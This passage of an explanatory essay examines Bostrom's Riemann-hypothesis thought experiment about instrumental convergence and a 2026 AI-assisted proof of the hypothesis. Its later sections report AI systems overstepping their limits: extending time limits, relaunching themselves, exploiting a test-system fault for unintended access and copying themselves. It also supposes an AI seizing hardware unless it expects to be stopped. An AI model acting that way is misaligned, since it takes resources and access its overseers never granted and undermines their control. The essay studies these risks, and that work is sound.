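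Another option is to penalise the AI for large effects on the world. Bostrom recalled the Riemann catastrophe when he suggested combining accurate answers with as little impact as possible, apart from the effects of people learning the answers. The main difficulty is measuring impact in a way that matches human ideas of what is large and small. The penalty must also be large enough. In the example, 10<sup>−7</sup> for each tenfold increase was enough to stop an AI that was rechecking its answer, but it would hardly deter one that could raise its chances by 80 percentage points. The penalty for taking over a planet would have to outweigh the most that the AI could gain by doing so.

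### Does rationality alone lead to this?

The Riemann story is supposed to illustrate instrumental convergence, which is a claim about agents with very different goals. Even if the argument holds for an AI that wants one proof, it may not hold for AIs with most other goals.

Nathaniel Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal. The six premises rely on a simple account, in which anything that makes success even slightly more likely promotes the goal.

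Gallow also examines whether it is rational to pursue whatever would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and might not work. Similarly, an AI that wanted to calculate the digits of π might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to repurpose humanity's atoms.

To test whether rationality alone leads agents to seek resources, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. Given any two options, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. With more options or a series of choices, Sia tends to favour actions that leave less to chance and actions that keep more choices open, and in many situations it tends to preserve its present desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

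The Riemann AI would be a very unusual Sia. An AI with random desires would almost certainly care what happens to the Solar System, and would be as likely to prefer leaving it alone as converting it. The fifth premise instead makes the Riemann AI indifferent to everything except the answer. Gallow's result therefore undermines the step from the story to AIs in general, but doesn't refute the story itself.

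It is not very reassuring, either, because Gallow also proves that if Sia has three options, there is at least a 25% chance that it will choose any given one, including the worst. That minimum halves with each extra option, so it is too low to be informative about a realistic choice among thousands of plans. Developers also don't pick an AI's desires at random. Gallow concludes that armchair reasoning can't settle how dangerous such an AI would be, and that researchers need to investigate what desires future systems are likely to have, if they have any.

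## What the 2026 proof and today's AI systems show

A hard proof may need new ideas more than extra hardware, although the Riemann story assumes that more hardware brings an answer closer. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Kai Williams, 2026) quotes a March 2026 interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. If that expectation is right, an AI that covered the Earth in computers might be no nearer to a proof.

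### What computing power can settle

Computing power could have refuted the hypothesis, because a single zero off the line would have been enough and a finite calculation can establish that one exists. David Platt and Tim Trudgian reported in 2021 that they had checked more than 12 trillion zeros, starting from the lowest, and found them all on the line.

Checking zeros one by one could never have proved the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many of them. A pattern can also hold in every case checked and fail later. The usual estimate of how many primes lie below *x* is too high for every large *x* that anyone has checked, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. The first such case is probably near 10<sup>316</sup>. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would have allowed exceptions, because "100%" here means a share that approaches 100% as more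 zeros are counted. In the same sense, 100% of whole numbers are non-squares, although there are infinitely many squares.

Because the hypothesis is true, an AI that could only check zeros could have converted the whole Solar System into computing hardware and still had no answer. It would have finished only if the hypothesis were false, by finding a counterexample.

A computer can also search for a proof directly. Checking a fully formal proof is mechanical, so a program could write out every possible text in order of length and test each one. If a proof exists, this method eventually finds it, but with 100 symbols to choose from, each extra symbol multiplies the number of texts by 100. A machine with 10<sup>30</sup> times more computing power could search texts only 15 symbols longer, because 100<sup>15</sup> is 10<sup>30</sup>.

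If one of the one-kilogram computers from Drexler's book tested a new text with every operation, it would get through all texts of up to 14 symbols in less than a year. In a year, enough of these computers to use the Sun's entire energy output would reach 25 symbols, which is less than half a line of print.

A capable AI would instead guess at a promising approach, try it on easy cases and drop it if it failed. More computing power would let it follow more approaches at once and check its reasoning more often. How much this helped would depend on how good its guesses were. Computing power can improve those too, because developers use it to train better models. An AI trying to find a proof might therefore seek more hardware to build a more capable successor.

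In August 2026, Anthropic described an example of guided search. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are other instances of the model working on parts of the task. They wrote hundreds of programs, ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

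Claude improved a result related to the hypothesis but did not prove the hypothesis itself. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised this to 67.2% by combining several earlier lines of research. The second session went deeper and used more subagents, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from extra computing. Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a full proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

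### How Alpöge and Claude proved it

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026, three months after that attempt. He found it with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of Alpöge's announcement, including his account of who did what. Alpöge wanted to combine two different ideas that appeared together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards the matching situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The announcement's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, about six weeks.

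The argument derives from one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a function with a repeated zero at each solution, as (*x* − 1)<sup>3</sup> has a triple zero at 1. A function's complexity limits its total number of zeros, so the more times each solution counts, the fewer solutions there can be. The method is hard to adapt to whole numbers because finding repeated zeros involves differentiation, and whole numbers have no ordinary derivative.

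Alpöge and Claude instead used a chain of "theta lifts", which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Each lift in the chain imitates one repetition of a zero. Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts for a weighted count of primes up to *X*. Alpöge expected that detail alone to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

The sceptics were therefore right that the proof needed new ideas, but an AI supplied some of them.

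Anthropic has not published how much computing power the work took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) guesses that it took at least 1,000 times as much as its author, a blogger, had used on a smaller mathematical project with $1,300 worth of AI subscriptions. The blogger had no inside information and based the guess on the speed of the work and the size of the result.

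The proof's length is a poor guide, though. Frank Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first put the written version at more than 250,000 pages but later called this a joke. The real figure is about 60,000, and Alpöge bet that most of the material would turn out to be unnecessary. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI. He says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he can repair it, the hypothesis will also have a proof that needed hardly any computing.

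### Checking the answer

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments precisely enough for a computer to check. The next day, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to rely on Alpöge's wording. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, also accepted the proof.

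These checks address most of the doubts that could keep the Riemann AI working after it had an answer. On the day of the announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that bugs in Lean's core had in the past let through proofs that 0 = 1. Independent checkers guard against this because they are unlikely to share the same bug. Two of them also have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

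Checking the proof was also quick. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker took under 28 minutes on the full proof.

A tiny doubt remains because the guarantee depends on set theory. That would be reason enough for Bostrom's AI to keep building computers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, however, announced after a day that they had "full confidence" and looked forward to mathematicians explaining the new ideas.

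### What the proof changes in the story

Alpöge and Claude settled the question without seizing resources or needing a planet's worth of computing, so the hypothesis is now a weaker example of a harmless question that might require enormous hardware. A storyteller could replace it with another open problem, or with Minsky's perfect chess, where the need for computing is much clearer.

The proof did not test Bostrom's argument, which concerns an AI that meets all six of his premises. A correct answer was not Claude's only final goal, and Claude had no decisive strategic advantage that would have stopped Anthropic from ending the project. The outcome counts against a simpler claim, that any AI capable enough to prove the hypothesis would try to take over the Solar System first.

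Forecasts made before the proof point to a less obvious risk. Olle Häggström (2026) noted in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that days before the announcement, the central estimate for a resolution on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035. Tao had recently suggested 2050. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which Claude did no better, putting the chance of a resolution within a 40-day window at 0.05%.

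An AI decides whether to seize hardware based on its own estimate of its chance of success without it. In the earlier example, an AI that could raise its chance of finding a proof from 10% to 90% would attempt a seizure if the odds of the seizure succeeding were better than one in nine. If it put its chance on the existing computers at 0.05% instead of 10%, it would accept odds of one in 1,800. These figures are only an illustration, because Claude's forecast covered a short period and was not an estimate of its own ability. But an AI that underrated itself would see more to gain from taking hardware, even if it could have found the proof on the existing computers.

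### The proof as a warning sign

Williams linked the proof to Bostrom's computronium scenario when he explained why the news excited people who work on AI, but most of the discussion was about what the proof implied for AI's abilities. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade but might soon be if the same process continued.

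In the thought experiment the hypothesis is only a harmless request, but as a canary it measures what AI can do.

Yudkowsky argued that methods good enough for this proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, agreed and feared that the best systems might be able to start a cycle of self-improvement within months. He also recalled Sutherland saying in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland later used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to run his checks on the proof.

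One reply is that the problem may have been easier than mathematicians thought. Soares accepted this, but answered that much more efficient AI algorithms might also be easier to find than expected.

Williams gave a better reason for doubt. He said the skill needed for such a proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. An AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. But he also thought the work resembled the mathematical optimisation that makes AI models more capable, so AI progress might speed up anyway.

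The disagreement depends largely on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. Lean can immediately check whether a step in a proof is valid. Testing a new training method can take a long and expensive experiment, and no checker can certify that the resulting model has the right goals. Progress could therefore be fast on tasks with clear tests but slow on making AI safe. An AI as powerful as the one in the Riemann story would then arrive sooner, but it would be no more likely to have a proof as its only goal.

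### Do AI systems take resources nobody gave them?

The August attempt on the hypothesis closely resembled the start of the story, since a person gave a capable AI the problem and let it choose its methods. But Claude needed encouragement to continue. Sumner's later messages were mostly variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself", and Anthropic thought they helped Claude overcome its doubts about making progress. An AI that wanted only the proof would not have needed this encouragement. Anthropic's account does not mention Claude trying to obtain more computing power, but the company was reporting a mathematical result and was not testing for this.

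Claude has also worked on mathematics for much longer with little supervision. In another project that began in August 2026, a team of Claude agents spent eleven days producing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement but wrote none of the mathematics.

Other systems have exceeded the limits on their work. *The AI Scientist* (Chris Lu, Cong Lu, Robert Tjarko Lange and colleagues, 2024) reports several cases involving a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. When some experiments ran over the time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept relaunching the system, and the number of running programs grew until a person stepped in.

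Only the first of these looks like an instrumental goal, because more time would have helped the system finish its experiment. The relaunching had no evident purpose and was probably a programming mistake. It is still a small example of unintended growth, similar to the case Yudkowsky worries about, in which an AI's many minor decisions add up to a disaster.

OpenAI described a clearer case in its 2024 system card for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. During a security test, the computer the model was supposed to attack failed to start. The model found a fault in the surrounding test system, gained access the testers had not meant to give it, and used that access to get the answer. OpenAI wrote that this showed key elements of instrumental convergence, because the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible without them.

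In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues looked for such behaviour with a set of tests called InstrumentalEval. They suspected that models rewarded directly for succeeding at tasks, such as o1, would be more prone to it than models trained mainly on people's ratings of their answers. In one early experiment, a model told to make money tried to copy itself as a way of doing so. This supports the idea that very different goals can lead to the same means, but making money has no natural end point, so the experiment resembles the paperclip story more than the Riemann one.

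All three reports concern models that are now old. They show that AI systems sometimes take more than their users meant to give them, the kind of small failure Yudkowsky predicted in 2001. This supports the first step of the Riemann story, in which an AI short of computing power looks for more.

The later steps require an AI that keeps acquiring resources after it has enough to do its job. The o1 model needed access to one system and got its answer once it had that access. The AI Scientist tried to get more time for particular experiments. Both cases fit an AI that takes whatever a task seems to require. Such an AI could still be very dangerous if a task seemed to require a great deal.

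Researchers could look for the unlimited version by giving an AI a problem, letting it find and verify the answer, and leaving it an easy way to get more computers. An AI of the kind Bostrom described would take the computers to reduce its remaining doubt about the answer, unless it expected people to notice and stop it.
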